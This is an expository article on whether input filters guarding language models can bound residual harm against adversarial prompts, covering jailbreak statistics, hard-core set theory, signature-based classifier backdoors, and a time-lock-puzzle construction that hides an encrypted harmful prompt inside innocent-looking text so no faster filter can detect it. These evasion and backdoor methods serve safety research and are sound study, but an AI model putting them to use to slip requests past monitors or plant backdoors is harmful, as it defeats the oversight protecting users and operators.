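# Limits of input filtering against adversarially chosen prompts: can residual harm be bounded?

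## What an input filter does and what residual harm measures

An input filter is a program that reads a prompt before a large language model does and either passes it on or blocks it. Companies that sell access to language models run these filters because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests still answers some of them, especially when a user words the request to get around the training (a technique called a jailbreak). A filter adds a check that the developer can tighten without retraining the model, but it also makes mistakes, and an attacker can search for them. Researchers use both measurement and mathematics to study how much harm can still get through when the attacker chooses the prompts. They have proved that certain filters must let harm through and that others catch every prompt in a specified set, but each proof depends on conditions that a real system may not meet.

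### One prompt on its way through

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a toxic chemical. The input filter checks the question before the model answers, so it has to predict from the question alone whether the answer would be harmful. If the question passes, the model reads the same text and either answers or refuses. An output filter then checks the answer and can block it.

Output filters differ in what they read. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paired an input filter with an output filter that reads only the answer and rescores it at every token, so that the system can cut it off midway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported that some harmful answers look innocent without the question, and replaced both filters with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt first and then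 the growing answer together with it. Customers can see the two points of intervention because Anthropic charges differently for requests blocked before its Claude models respond and requests blocked midstream. OpenAI describes the same pair of checks for its image generator, one on the input and one on the finished picture.

A prompt can therefore end in four ways. The input filter blocks it, the model refuses, the output filter blocks the answer, or the user gets an answer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports these outcomes for a filter called Jev. The model answered 527 of 720 prompts labelled harmful without Jev, and 17 with input filtering. Jev blocked 698 of the 720 at the input, and also blocked 24 harmless prompts. These are good results, but the prompts came from fixed public test sets, and nobody had chosen them to get past Jev.

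The filter is usually much smaller than the model behind it, because a company has to run it on every prompt, including millions of harmless ones, while the user waits. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes filters for Google's Gemini models, points out that checking every exchange with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost. Small guard models, which are language models that only filter, are therefore popular. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than GPT-5 or Gemini. Even small guard models can be slow. OpenAI gives size as a reason to prefer its own guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, but warns that it can take a lot of time and computing power.

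Filters can save compute by running their more demanding checks on only part of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues run a lightweight classifier first, so that a second one, which needs more compute, reads only about a tenth of the traffic. Kramár and colleagues use a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes as it processes the text. The probe classifies the clear cases, and only the doubtful ones go to a language model.

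### Putting a number on harm

Measuring how much harm gets past a filter requires a definition of harm. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) use a harm predicate h(x, y), which equals 1 if the pair of prompt x and answer y is harmful and 0 if it is not. A theorem can take h as given, but experimenters have to build it, and their choice affects the result. Dutt and colleagues used a rule based on keywords and phrases. Cunningham and colleagues had language models grade each answer against a checklist, and counted it as harmful if it scored at least half as many points as the answer of a model without safeguards.

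Neither method is very reliable. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares two language models as judges of other models' answers. The two agreed closely on how often a model refuses harmless requests, but differed substantially in their counts of harmful compliance, which is what residual harm has to count. Keyword rules make more obvious mistakes. In the Jev experiment, one of them recorded a refusal where the model had given a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties. Any h also depends on a policy decision. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and much of ordinary security work falls in between, where the same request can help a defender or an attacker.

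With h fixed, write F for the filter and D for a distribution of prompts, that is, a rule for how likely each prompt is to arrive. The residual harm is

R(F, D) = Pr[x drawn from D passes F and the answer y satisfies h(x, y) = 1].

A miss is a prompt that passes the filter F and gets a harmful answer. The opposite error is a false refusal, in which F blocks a harmless prompt. The benign distribution G covers the harmless prompts that F should let through, and the false refusal rate φ is the probability that F blocks a prompt drawn from G.

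We can split R into two factors, R = p × m, where p is the probability that a prompt from D would draw a harmful answer if there were no filter, and m is the share of those prompts that the filter lets through. Both depend on D, so the miss rate m is not a fixed property of the filter, though people often speak of it as one.

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, and one in a thousand would draw a harmful answer. The filter catches 99% of those thousand, so ten get through. An attacker then works out what the ten had in common and sends only prompts of that sort. Most of these new prompts get past the filter, and most would draw a harmful answer.

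| | Ordinary traffic | The attacker's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Would draw a harmful answer (p) | 0.001 | 0.8 |
| Share of those that pass the filter (m) | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Residual harm (R = p × m) | 0.00001 | 0.72 |

The residual harm is 72,000 times higher in the right-hand column, and nobody has touched the filter.

### Blocking everything

A filter that blocks every prompt has no residual harm on any distribution (R = 0), but its false refusal rate φ is 1. A filter that ignores the prompt and blocks at random half of the time halves R for every D, but it also turns away half of the harmless users. A claim about how low residual harm can go therefore needs a limit on false refusals. For example, the claim that no filter of some kind gets R below 0.1 is false if that kind includes the filter that blocks everything, but the claim that no such filter with φ under 1% gets R below 0.1 might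 be true and would be worth proving. Ball and colleagues include such a limit by requiring the filter to accept prompts from a benign generator with high probability.

Anthropic has released a model with something close to the absurd filter. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Blocked queries went to a less capable model, so a user whose harmless query was blocked got a worse answer rather than none. An update in August 2026 reduced the number of queries diverted this way by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

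The episode also shows that φ, like R, depends on a distribution. At launch, the false refusal rate must have been close to 1 for someone who asked Fable 5 only about biology. The average over all users, including programmers, would have been far lower, so a single overall rate can hide a subject in which the filter blocks nearly everything.

### Average traffic, the worst prompt and many attempts

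"How much harm gets through?" can mean at least three things, and a reassuring answer to one of them settles neither of the others.

An operator who samples real traffic measures the average rate of harmful answers, which is ten per million prompts in the invented example. If the attacker sends one prompt in 10,000, the average rises to about 82 per million. That still looks small, but the attacker's prompts now account for nearly nine tenths of the harm.

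Worst-case residual harm is the maximum, over all possible prompts x, of the probability that x passes the filter and draws a harmful answer. It can be close to 1 even when the average is 0.00001. Sampling cannot rule this out, because the worst prompt may be one that no ordinary user would type. Bounding the maximum requires a proof that covers every prompt in a set, including those that nobody has written yet.

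An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 0.00001 and 100,000 attempts, that chance is 63%. The formula probably understates the attacker's chance of success, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, and a technique that worked once will often work again. In one of the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, people paid to attack an earlier system found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 queries, or about one per 53,000. That rate is low, but an attacker who has found one weakness can keep using it.

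Repetition can also work against the attacker. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert needs detailed and reliable answers to most of the questions that come up in a long technical process, so they concentrate on jailbreaks that work across a whole domain. If a project needs ten answers, and the attacker has an independent one-half chance of getting each in a single try, the chance of getting all ten is about one in a thousand. If a single answer is enough to cause the harm, the chance remains one half.

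### What makes a filter bounded

If a filter had unlimited resources and could compute h, it could run the model on the prompt many times, apply h to the answers and then decide whether to block the prompt. That would largely solve the problem. The impossibility results therefore concern filters with limited resources, and they differ in which resource is limited.

A filter may be limited in its computation, its queries to the model, or its access to information. Ball and colleagues consider filters that run significantly faster than the model and prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that there are models no such filter can protect. Dutt and colleagues allow at most q calls to the model per prompt, where a call might return a sample answer or an answer's probability. Their filters choose among candidate answers, so they are not strictly input filters. Some filters receive only the prompt,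 some also receive the answer, and some can inspect the model's weights or activations. In Ball and colleagues' setting, the filter may query the model during training but has no access to the weights.

In practice, a filter can have one of these limits without the other. A probe does very little computation of its own and makes no extra queries, but it reads the activations the large model computes while processing the prompt. A theorem about filters that have both little compute and no access to the model's internals therefore does not automatically apply to probes.

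The limit on computation needs one idea from cryptography. Take two distributions, P and Q, and an algorithm that receives a single sample and either accepts or rejects it. The algorithm's advantage is the difference between its acceptance rates on P and on Q. The two distributions are computationally indistinguishable to a class of algorithms if every algorithm in the class has an advantage close to zero. Put as a game: someone tosses a fair coin, draws a sample from P or from Q accordingly, and asks the algorithm which it was. With an advantage of at most δ, it is right with probability at most 1/2 + δ/2. (Cryptographers make "close to zero" precise by letting a key length λ grow. They call an advantage negligible if it eventually falls below 1/λᶜ for every fixed c.)

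Two distributions can be indistinguishable in this sense and still barely overlap. For example, a pseudorandom generator might stretch a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so a truly random string is almost never one of its outputs. With unlimited time, one could check whether a string came from the generator by trying every seed. Cryptographers believe, but haven't proved, that no feasible program can tell the generator's outputs from random strings noticeably better than by guessing. Only the limit on computing time hides the difference, so an algorithm with more time may detect it.

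An input filter is an algorithm of just this kind, with "pass" for "accept". Let A be an attacker's distribution. If F blocks at most a share φ of the benign prompts, and its advantage in telling A from G is at most δ, then it must pass at least 1 − φ − δ of the attacker's prompts. If, besides, every prompt in A draws a harmful answer with probability at least η once it reaches the model, then

R(F, A) ≥ η(1 − φ − δ).

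With η = 0.8, φ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, residual harm is at least 0.79. This is a harm floor, a positive level that no filter in the class can reduce residual harm below without exceeding the limit on false refusals. The algebra is simple, but it is much harder to establish whether a distribution like A exists for a given model and whether an attacker could produce prompts from it.

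## How a filter's misses can be concentrated in what an attacker sends

Against a particular filter, a distribution like A can consist of a single prompt. Let x* be a prompt that passes the filter and draws a harmful answer with probability η. If the attacker sends only x*, residual harm is η, however well the filter does on ordinary traffic. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond Perturbations* that nobody can guarantee a classifier a low error rate on arbitrary test examples, because an adversary can find one mistake and repeat it. One of their cases is the detection of explicit images, where spammers produce endless variations that evade the detector.

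They also tried it on a small scale. They trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters, picked out letters that it got wrong, and repeated these many times in the test set. Letting the classifier decline to answer doesn't help if it settles what to decline before it has seen the test set. (Their own method looks at the whole unlabelled batch first, and comes with guarantees.)

An operator can stop an attacker who has only one prompt, x*, by blocking it once somebody notices it or by blocking exact repeats automatically. But if ordinary traffic contains a thousand different prompts that the filter misses, the attacker can draw from those thousand at random, and every one of them gets through. In general, if an attacker samples from the ordinary distribution D restricted to the filter's misses, residual harm is 1, whether the misses were one prompt in a hundred or one in a billion.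 A tiny average residual harm on D therefore gives no bound on what an attacker can do.

### When a low average carries over

Some attackers can't depart very far from ordinary traffic, and against them a low average is worth something. Let r(x) be the probability that prompt x passes the filter and then draws a harmful answer, so that R(F, D) is the sum of D(x)·r(x) over all prompts. Assume that the attacker's distribution D′ gives no prompt more than K times the probability that D gives it. Then

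R(F, D′) = Σ D′(x)·r(x) ≤ Σ K·D(x)·r(x) = K·R(F, D).

If the attacker's distribution D′ never gives a prompt more than K times its probability under D, the distribution of ordinary traffic, then D is a mixture that draws from D′ with probability 1/K and from some other distribution otherwise. *Amplifying Hardness* (Princeton lecture notes, 2006) shows this for the case where D is uniform. The attacker's prompts are therefore distributed like a part of ordinary traffic that makes up one prompt in K.

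The service in the earlier example has R(F, D) = 0.00001. A new customer whose staff ask about chemistry ten times as often as other users, but otherwise ask the same things, has K = 10 and residual harm of at most 0.0001. With K = 1,000 the limit is 0.01, which some operators could accept. With K = 100,000 it is 1, which makes the bound vacuous. The attacker in that example had 72,000 times the ordinary residual harm, so K must have been at least 72,000.

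We cannot improve the bound without knowing more about the filter, because an attacker can reach it for any K up to 1/R(F, D) by sending the prompts the filter misses K times as often as ordinary users do and sending all other prompts less often. For a carefully composed prompt, K is too large for the bound to be useful. If ordinary users would type the prompt once in 10²⁰ prompts, an attacker who always sends it has K = 10²⁰, and if they would never type it, no finite K exists.

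Goldwasser and colleagues use a bound that adds where this one multiplies. Theirs concerns refusals, but the same algebra works for harm:

R(F, D′) ≤ R(F, D) + TV(D, D′).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of prompts. If attackers control 1% of a service's traffic and can send whatever they like, K may be infinite, but the total variation distance is at most 0.01, so residual harm over the whole traffic rises by at most one percentage point. The additive bound is useless for the attackers' prompts alone, because the distance is 1 when those prompts never occur in ordinary traffic and can be 0.999 even for an attacker who stays within K = 1,000.

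The operator needs to know R(F, D), and estimating it requires checking many answers. If the operator checks a million ordinary answers and finds none harmful, they can conclude with 95% confidence that R(F, D) is below about three in a million. At K = 1,000, that bound becomes 0.3%.

### One set of prompts against every filter

So far the attacker has had to beat only one filter, which the operator can retrain on the prompts it missed. The retrained filter will miss other prompts, but there may be several filters whose misses don't overlap, so that together they catch everything. An attacker would do much better with a fixed set of prompts that defeats every filter the operator has the resources to run.

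Suppose each prompt x is a string of bits, and let f(x) be 1 if x would draw a harmful answer and 0 if not. A filter is then a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates, and its size is the number of gates. Kumar (2025) explains in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* that it is easy to build a set of inputs on which a single circuit does no better than a coin toss. The set consists of the inputs that the circuit gets wrong and an equal number that it gets right. It is harder to find one set that does this to all circuits at once.

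Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that such a set exists if f is already somewhat hard. Suppose every circuit of size s gets f wrong on at least a share α of all inputs. Then for any ε > 0 there is a set H, called a hard-core set, whose share of the inputs is at least a constant times α, such that every circuit of size s′ gets f right on at most a share ½ + ε of H. The size s′ is smaller than s, by a factor of about log(1/α)/ε² in the best version of the result.

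Holenstein later raised the share of H to 2α, though the loss in size then also grows with the length of the input. 2α is the maximum, because a circuit that guesses on a set of share 2α and is right everywhere else has an overall error of exactly α. The original lemma treats all inputs as equally likely, which prompts aren't, but *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) states it for an arbitrary distribution D. H is then a weighting of the inputs that never exceeds 1/(2α) times D, which is the density-ratio condition again.

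The lemma's conclusion covers much smaller filters than its assumption does. The Princeton notes give s′ = ε²s / (100·log(1/(αε))), so for α = ε = 0.01, s′ is about ten million times smaller than s. To conclude that every filter of a given size fails almost completely on H, we therefore have to assume that even a filter ten million times larger would mislabel at least 1% of prompts.

Only part of that factor is slack in the proof. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024), in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting*, proved that a loss of order 1/ε² is unavoidable for some functions, and their starting point shows why. Suppose a prompt is harmful exactly when more than half of k warning signs are present. A filter that reads only half of the signs is wrong on more than a fifth of the inputs, so the label is moderately hard. But on any set containing a fixed share of the inputs, at least one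 sign matches the label more than half the time, by a margin of order 1/√k. With 10,000 signs, the margin is of the order of one percentage point. No choice of H can remove this margin, even against filters that read only one sign. Kumar extended the result to almost all settings of the parameters, using a random function of some of the input bits. Neither proof shows whether the harm label of an actual language model behaves like this.

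### Why the lemma holds

Noam Nisan's short proof uses a game between a filter designer and an attacker. The designer picks a circuit of size s′, and the attacker picks a distribution H that gives no input more than 1/α times its ordinary probability. The designer tries to maximize the circuit's edge on H, which is the probability that it is right minus the probability that it is wrong, and the attacker tries to minimize it.

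An attacker who moves second wins easily, by looking at the circuit and spreading H over its mistakes. But the lemma requires the attacker to win while moving first, before seeing the circuit. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, the order of play makes no difference in a game of this kind, as long as both sides may choose at random among their moves. So it is enough to show that the attacker has a good reply to any random mixture of small circuits.

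A vote among t circuits drawn from such a mixture, with t of order log(1/(αε))/ε², is itself a circuit of size at most s, so by assumption it is wrong on at least a share α of the inputs. The attacker spreads H over those inputs. If a random circuit from the mixture has an edge of ε or more on an input, the vote almost always gets that input right, so very few such inputs can be among the vote's mistakes. The mixture therefore has an edge below ε on nearly all of H, and its average edge over H is close to zero. The loss in size arises because the vote needs t small circuits.

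In this version, H may depend on ε. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) gives a stronger version in which a single distribution works for every ε, though the size of the circuits it is hard for still shrinks in proportion to ε².

The game shows that H exists without producing it. Impagliazzo's other proof is an algorithm, and Klivans and Servedio noticed that it is a form of boosting, the machine-learning technique of combining many weak predictors into a strong one. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that there is no hard-core set, so some small circuit has an edge on every permitted weighting of the inputs. The algorithm finds such a circuit for the ordinary weighting, shifts weight towards the inputs that circuit got wrong, finds another circuit with an edge on the new weighting, and continues for about 1/ε² rounds. The majority vote of these circuits is right on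 more than a share 1 − α of the inputs, which contradicts the hardness of f. Blanc and colleagues explain that the booster must be "smooth", meaning that it never puts too much weight on any one input, because the assumption covers only weightings under the density limit.

The procedure is an idealised kind of adversarial training, in which developers collect the prompts that the current filters get wrong, train another small filter on them, and add it to the ensemble. Either the ensemble ends up with few errors, or the process reaches a hard-core weighting of prompts, on which no small filter does much better than guessing.

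### Misses against false refusals on a hard-core set

Let half the weight of H lie on harmful prompts and half on harmless ones. Let m be the filter's miss rate on the harmful half and φ_H its false refusal rate on the harmless half. The filter is right when it blocks a harmful prompt or passes a harmless one, so by the lemma

½(1 − m) + ½(1 − φ_H) ≤ ½ + ε,

and therefore m + φ_H ≥ 1 − 2ε.

If ε = 0.01 and the filter refuses 5% of the harmless prompts in H, it misses at least 93% of the harmful ones. This assumes that H is split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts, which is hardly an extra assumption. The circuits that call every prompt harmful or every prompt harmless are tiny, so each is right on at most ½ + ε of H. The harmful share of H must therefore be within ε of one half.

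The false refusal rate within H, φ_H, can be high, though, while the rate over all benign prompts stays low. If α = 0.01, H takes up 2% of traffic and its harmless half about 1%. A filter that could recognise H and blocked all of it would have no misses there, and its false refusal rate over all benign prompts would rise by only about one percentage point, which many operators would accept. The inequality therefore gives a harm floor only if something stops the operator from refusing most of H, such as a limit on false refusals within the subject that H covers. The earlier formula, R(F, A) ≥ η(1 − φ − δ), doesn't need a separate limit within that subject, because it requires the attacker's prompts to be indistinguishable from the whole benign distribution.

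A low measured average also limits how common a hard-core set can be. The harmful half of H makes up a share α of ordinary traffic. If the filter misses 93% of it and the model answers, R(F, D) is at least 0.93α. In a service with R(F, D) = 0.00001, α is therefore at most about one in 90,000. A more common hard-core set would show up in ordinary traffic as either harm or many false refusals in one area.

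### A group of prompts with one hidden bit

A hypothetical example shows what the attacker needs to know. A system receives a million prompts a day, and visible features identify a group of 20,000 (2%) of them. Exactly half the prompts in this group lead to harm, and a hidden bit determines which ones. The large model can compute this bit while answering, but the filter cannot. All prompts outside the group are harmless, and the model answers every prompt that reaches it.

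| | Filter passes the group | Filter blocks the group |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals among all harmless prompts | 0 | 1.01% |
| False refusals among the group's harmless prompts | 0 | 100% |
| Residual harm, ordinary traffic | 0.01 | 0 |
| Residual harm, attacker who draws from the group but cannot see the bit | 0.5 | 0 |
| Residual harm, attacker who can set the bit | 1 | 0 |

If the attacker can't see the bit either, half of what they send is still harmful by chance, compared with all of it if they can see the bit. The density-ratio bound is exact in both cases. Drawing at random from the 2% of traffic gives K = 50 and a bound of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. Drawing only from the harmful half gives K = 100 and a bound of 100 × 0.01 = 1.

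How much of the group the operator can block depends on the limit on false refusals. If the filter may refuse at most 0.5% of harmless prompts, it can block just under half of the group, chosen at random, and an attacker who sets the bit has residual harm of about 0.5. If the limit is 0.1%, it can block about a tenth, and residual harm is 0.9. Larger groups are harder to block. If the group made up 20% of traffic, the filter could block only 9% of the group even with a limit of 1%.

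Usually the visible features will say something about the bit. So let there be a visible sign, some turn of phrase perhaps, that matches the bit with probability q, and let the filter block those prompts in the group whose sign points to harm. It then misses a share 1 − q of the harmful prompts and refuses a share 1 − q of the harmless ones. The two shares add up to 1 − 2ε if we write q as ½ + ε, so this filter sits exactly on the limit derived above. The residual harm depends on which of the two properties the attacker controls:

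| Sign matches bit (q) | Ordinary traffic | Attacker draws from the group at random | Attacker sets the bit but not the sign | Attacker picks the sign but cannot see the bit | Attacker sets both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

A better sign helps a great deal against everyone except the attacker in the last column. At q = 99%, the prompts this attacker needs, harmful ones with a harmless sign, make up only one in 10,000 of ordinary traffic. Someone who tries prompts at random will take a long time to find one, but an attacker who can write such a prompt deliberately needs only one attempt.

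### Every label, cut into pieces

In the example, the visible features happened to leave a group in which harm was a fair coin toss. Casacuberta and colleagues show that, as far as limited filters can detect, every label behaves roughly like this, although the probability of harm need not be one half. They start from multicalibration, an idea from the study of algorithmic fairness. Suppose a predictor gives each prompt a risk score. The predictor is calibrated if, say, a tenth of the prompts that it scores at 10% are harmful, and multicalibrated if this also holds within every group in some large collection, such as all the groups that small circuits can pick out. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who introduced the notion, proved that a multicalibrated predictor of moderate complexity exists for any label.

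Such a predictor divides the prompts into only on the order of 1/ε pieces, one for each score. A circuit that makes on the order of 1/ε² calls to small circuits can compute which piece a prompt belongs to. Let v be the share of harmful prompts in a piece. Within that piece, no small circuit can distinguish the harm label from a coin that comes up "harmful" with probability v with an advantage greater than ε.

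Within the piece, a small filter can therefore barely distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The rates at which it passes them differ by at most ε/(v(1 − v)), so its miss rate and false refusal rate in the piece add up to at least 1 − ε/(v(1 − v)). If ε = 0.001 and a tenth of the piece is harmful (v = 0.1), a filter that refuses 5% of the harmless prompts misses at least 93.8% of the harmful ones. A filter of this size can usefully decide only how much of each piece to block. Blocking all of the piece in this example would refuse nine harmless prompts for every harmful one.

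This gives a stronger form of Impagliazzo's lemma that doesn't assume f is hard and yields a hard-core set in every piece that is not too small, rather than a single set. Reweighting a piece until harmful and harmless prompts count equally gives its hard-core set. In a piece that is 10% harmful, this set consists of the harmful tenth and an equal weight of harmless prompts, or 20% of the piece. In general, the set makes up a share 2b of the piece, where b is the smaller of v and 1 − v. The original lemma follows as the special case where every circuit of size s is wrong on at least a share α of inputs. Then b must average at least α over the pieces, because otherwise guessing the majority label in each piece would be wrong on less than a share α of inputs.

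The theorem doesn't assume that harm is hard to predict. If small filters can predict it almost perfectly, b is close to zero in nearly every piece, and the hard-core sets shrink to almost nothing. The theorem also exempts very small pieces, which make up a negligible part of ordinary traffic but could supply everything an attacker sends. It covers only how complex the partition is to evaluate. Learning the partition from examples can be much harder, so an operator may never obtain the scores, even though the theorem guarantees that they exist.

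### Whether anyone can find the harmful half

A hard-core set leads to harm only if someone can send prompts from its harmful half, and the lemma provides no way to do this. Its main assumption even seems to make this harder. The label f is hard for circuits of size s, which are far larger than the filters in question, so an attacker who labels prompts by computing f will also make mistakes unless they have even more computing power than that. They can instead send prompts to the model and see what comes back. But if α is 0.01 and they draw from ordinary traffic, only about one prompt in a hundred comes from the harmful half, and the operator may be watching.

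An attacker can get around this by choosing the label first and then building the prompt to fit. This is the attacker in the table above who sets the bit rather than computing it. Similarly, someone who multiplies large primes knows whether they used two or three, but there is no known fast way to tell from the product alone. The attacker needs a sampler, a procedure that quickly produces prompts whose label is known to the person running it but hidden from the filter. Ball and colleagues supply one using time-lock puzzles, which take a fixed amount of computing time to solve.

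A defender can also benefit when inputs that fool a filter exist but are hard to find. In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) accept that an image classifier will always have such inputs, and try to hide them from the attacker. They train many two-way classifiers, each on a different random split of the classes, and keep the splits secret. The system names a class only if the combined answers are close enough to that class's pattern of splits, and otherwise abstains. An attacker who doesn't know the splits can't tell which way to change an image. As the number of classes grows, the error rate under attack approaches twice the ordinary error rate. However, the proof rests on an assumption about the individual classifiers that they could test only by experiment. It also covers only attackers who must choose all their queries in advance,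 not those who adapt tens of thousands of queries to the answers.

When the attacker holds a secret, the guarantees favor the attacker instead. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a company that pays an outside firm to train a classifier. A dishonest firm can return a classifier with a backdoor and keep the key. Anyone with the key can slightly alter any input so that the classifier gives whatever output they want. If the classifier is an input filter, they can get any harmful prompt past it.

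One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier behaves like the original unless the input carries a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm that lacks the key and can only query the two classifiers will find an input on which they differ. Seeing examples of signed inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Tests on ordinary data don't reveal the change either, because signed inputs practically never occur there. Average residual harm therefore stays as low as before, while the key holder's is close to η. Unlike a hard-core set, which takes up a definite share of the traffic, the signed inputs are so rare that the density ratio K is astronomically large, and only the key holder can find them.

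Inspecting a classifier may not reveal a backdoor. For random Fourier features, a simple learning method, researchers have described a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and training data, assuming that a certain lattice problem is hard. A dishonest firm can plant it by running the standard training procedure on the data it was given and tampering only with the random numbers. Such backdoors also make it hard to certify that a finished classifier is robust. If a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers and allowed such a backdoor, there would be another classifier in which every input has a nearby altered version that fools it, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one.

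Some defences don't require finding the backdoor. A buyer can add random noise to each input, which works if they know roughly how large the alterations are, but a firm that expects the noise can plan for it. Further training is less promising, because the signature backdoor can survive it. The buyer could also demand proof that the firm ran an agreed training procedure with properly generated random numbers, but the buyer must know which procedure to ask for.

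All of this requires the attacker to have trained the filter or tampered with its training. An ordinary user has no key to an honestly trained filter and would need some other advantage, such as help from a model that can do more computation than the filter.

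## The proof that some models cannot be protected by a weaker filter

If a model can do more computation than its filter, it can read messages that the filter cannot. Ball and colleagues based a theorem on this difference. They represent harmless traffic by a benign generator G, a program that writes harmless prompts at random. Informally, the theorem is that for every G whose prompts are unpredictable enough, there are a model M′ and an adversarial generator G′ with two properties. Prompts from G′ make M′ answer harmfully, and no filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell them from prompts written by G.

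The order of "for every" and "there exist" matters. G comes first, so every description of harmless traffic has its own bad pair M′ and G′, and an operator can't avoid this result by describing that traffic better. The filters come last, so one pair defeats all fast filters, including those trained on examples from G′. A hard-core set also defeats every small filter, but here the attacker can also write the prompts quickly.

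However, the theorem also gets to choose the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes from an MIT course, stress that M′ is a newly built wrapper around an ordinary model M, and that the theorem does not show any deployed model to be vulnerable already. (The lecturer was Greg Gluch, one of the people who proved the theorem.)

The full version starts from a model M that takes about t steps per token, and from a list of harmful prompts. It then promises three things about M′ and G′:

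- If G′ hides a harmful prompt m inside an innocent-looking one, M′ answers almost exactly as M would have answered m.
- On nearly all prompts from G, M′ behaves just like M, so ordinary testing will rarely reveal the difference.
- For some constant ε between 0 and 1, no filter that takes far fewer than t^ε steps can tell the prompts of G′ from those of G with more than a small advantage.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) first released the result in July of that year, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They presented it as a lesson about minds, arguing that nobody can make an AI system safe by leaving the thinking to the model and the judgment to filters around it. The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, keeps the main theorem and its proof, moves the philosophical argument and two further theorems to the appendix, and adds experiments.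 It also has a new title, though the conference's website still lists the paper under the original one.

### A puzzle that takes time to solve

A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of work. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the best-known one in 1996. The maker multiplies two large secret primes to get n, picks a random number r below n, and chooses a number of steps t. To find the solution s, a solver squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, squares that, and so on, t times:

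s = r^(2^t) mod n.

With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. (The third value, for example, is the remainder when 16² = 256 is divided by 77.) Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip most of this work. By Euler's theorem, adding a multiple of (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60 to the exponent doesn't change the result. The exponent is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16.

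The shortcut saves little in a puzzle this small, and anyone can see that the values repeat every four steps. But if n has 2,048 bits and t is a trillion, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications and everyone else needs a trillion. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring starts from the previous result.

The formal guarantee is that no feasible circuit of depth t^ε or less can distinguish a puzzle with one solution from a puzzle with another, except with negligible advantage. Depth counts the steps that must run in sequence, so running thousands of checks in parallel doesn't help a filter.

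Cryptographers believe from decades of experience that repeated squaring has this property, but nobody has proved it, and a large quantum computer could factor n and solve the puzzle quickly. Researchers have since built puzzles from a lattice problem that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those puzzles. Their informal theorem assumes only that time-lock puzzles exist, while the full proof relies on repeated squaring.

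### Hiding the puzzle in an ordinary prompt

G′ hides the puzzle in random choices, because a filter could block any prompt that consisted of huge numbers. Like a language model, G assigns a probability to each possible next token and uses random bits to pick one. G′ runs the same program but replaces the random bits with a string R, which contains a puzzle and the harmful prompt m encrypted with the puzzle's solution. The result is a prompt that G could have written, such as a long question about gardening. Its wording is ordinary, and the message is encoded only in which of G's many possible prompts G′ produces.

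M′ has to recover R from the text. This would be easy if G picked uniformly from a numbered list of prompts, because G′ could treat R as a number and send the prompt in that position. But G makes some tokens likelier than others. If a token has probability 1/4, the obvious method is to draw two random bits and write the token only if both are 0. A reader who sees a different token then knows that the bits were 01, 10 or 11, but not which. Ball and colleagues' method, which they call recoverable-randomness sampling, carries this uncertainty (log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits) forward and uses it to choose the next token. By the end, the text determines every bit of R.

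Rounding makes the sampler's distribution over prompts differ very slightly from G's. If prompts have up to L binary tokens and the sampler calculates to P bits of precision, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most of order L·2^L/2^P, so setting P about 100 above L makes it negligible.

The filter can also recover R, because G is public and reading the bits back is fast. It lacks only the time to solve the puzzle. R must therefore look random, since any visible pattern would reveal G′. A raw puzzle has patterns. For example, a product n of two large primes is always odd, while half of all random numbers are even. So R instead contains a hash of n (a scrambled and slightly shortened version) and a description of the hash function, which together look almost uniformly random.

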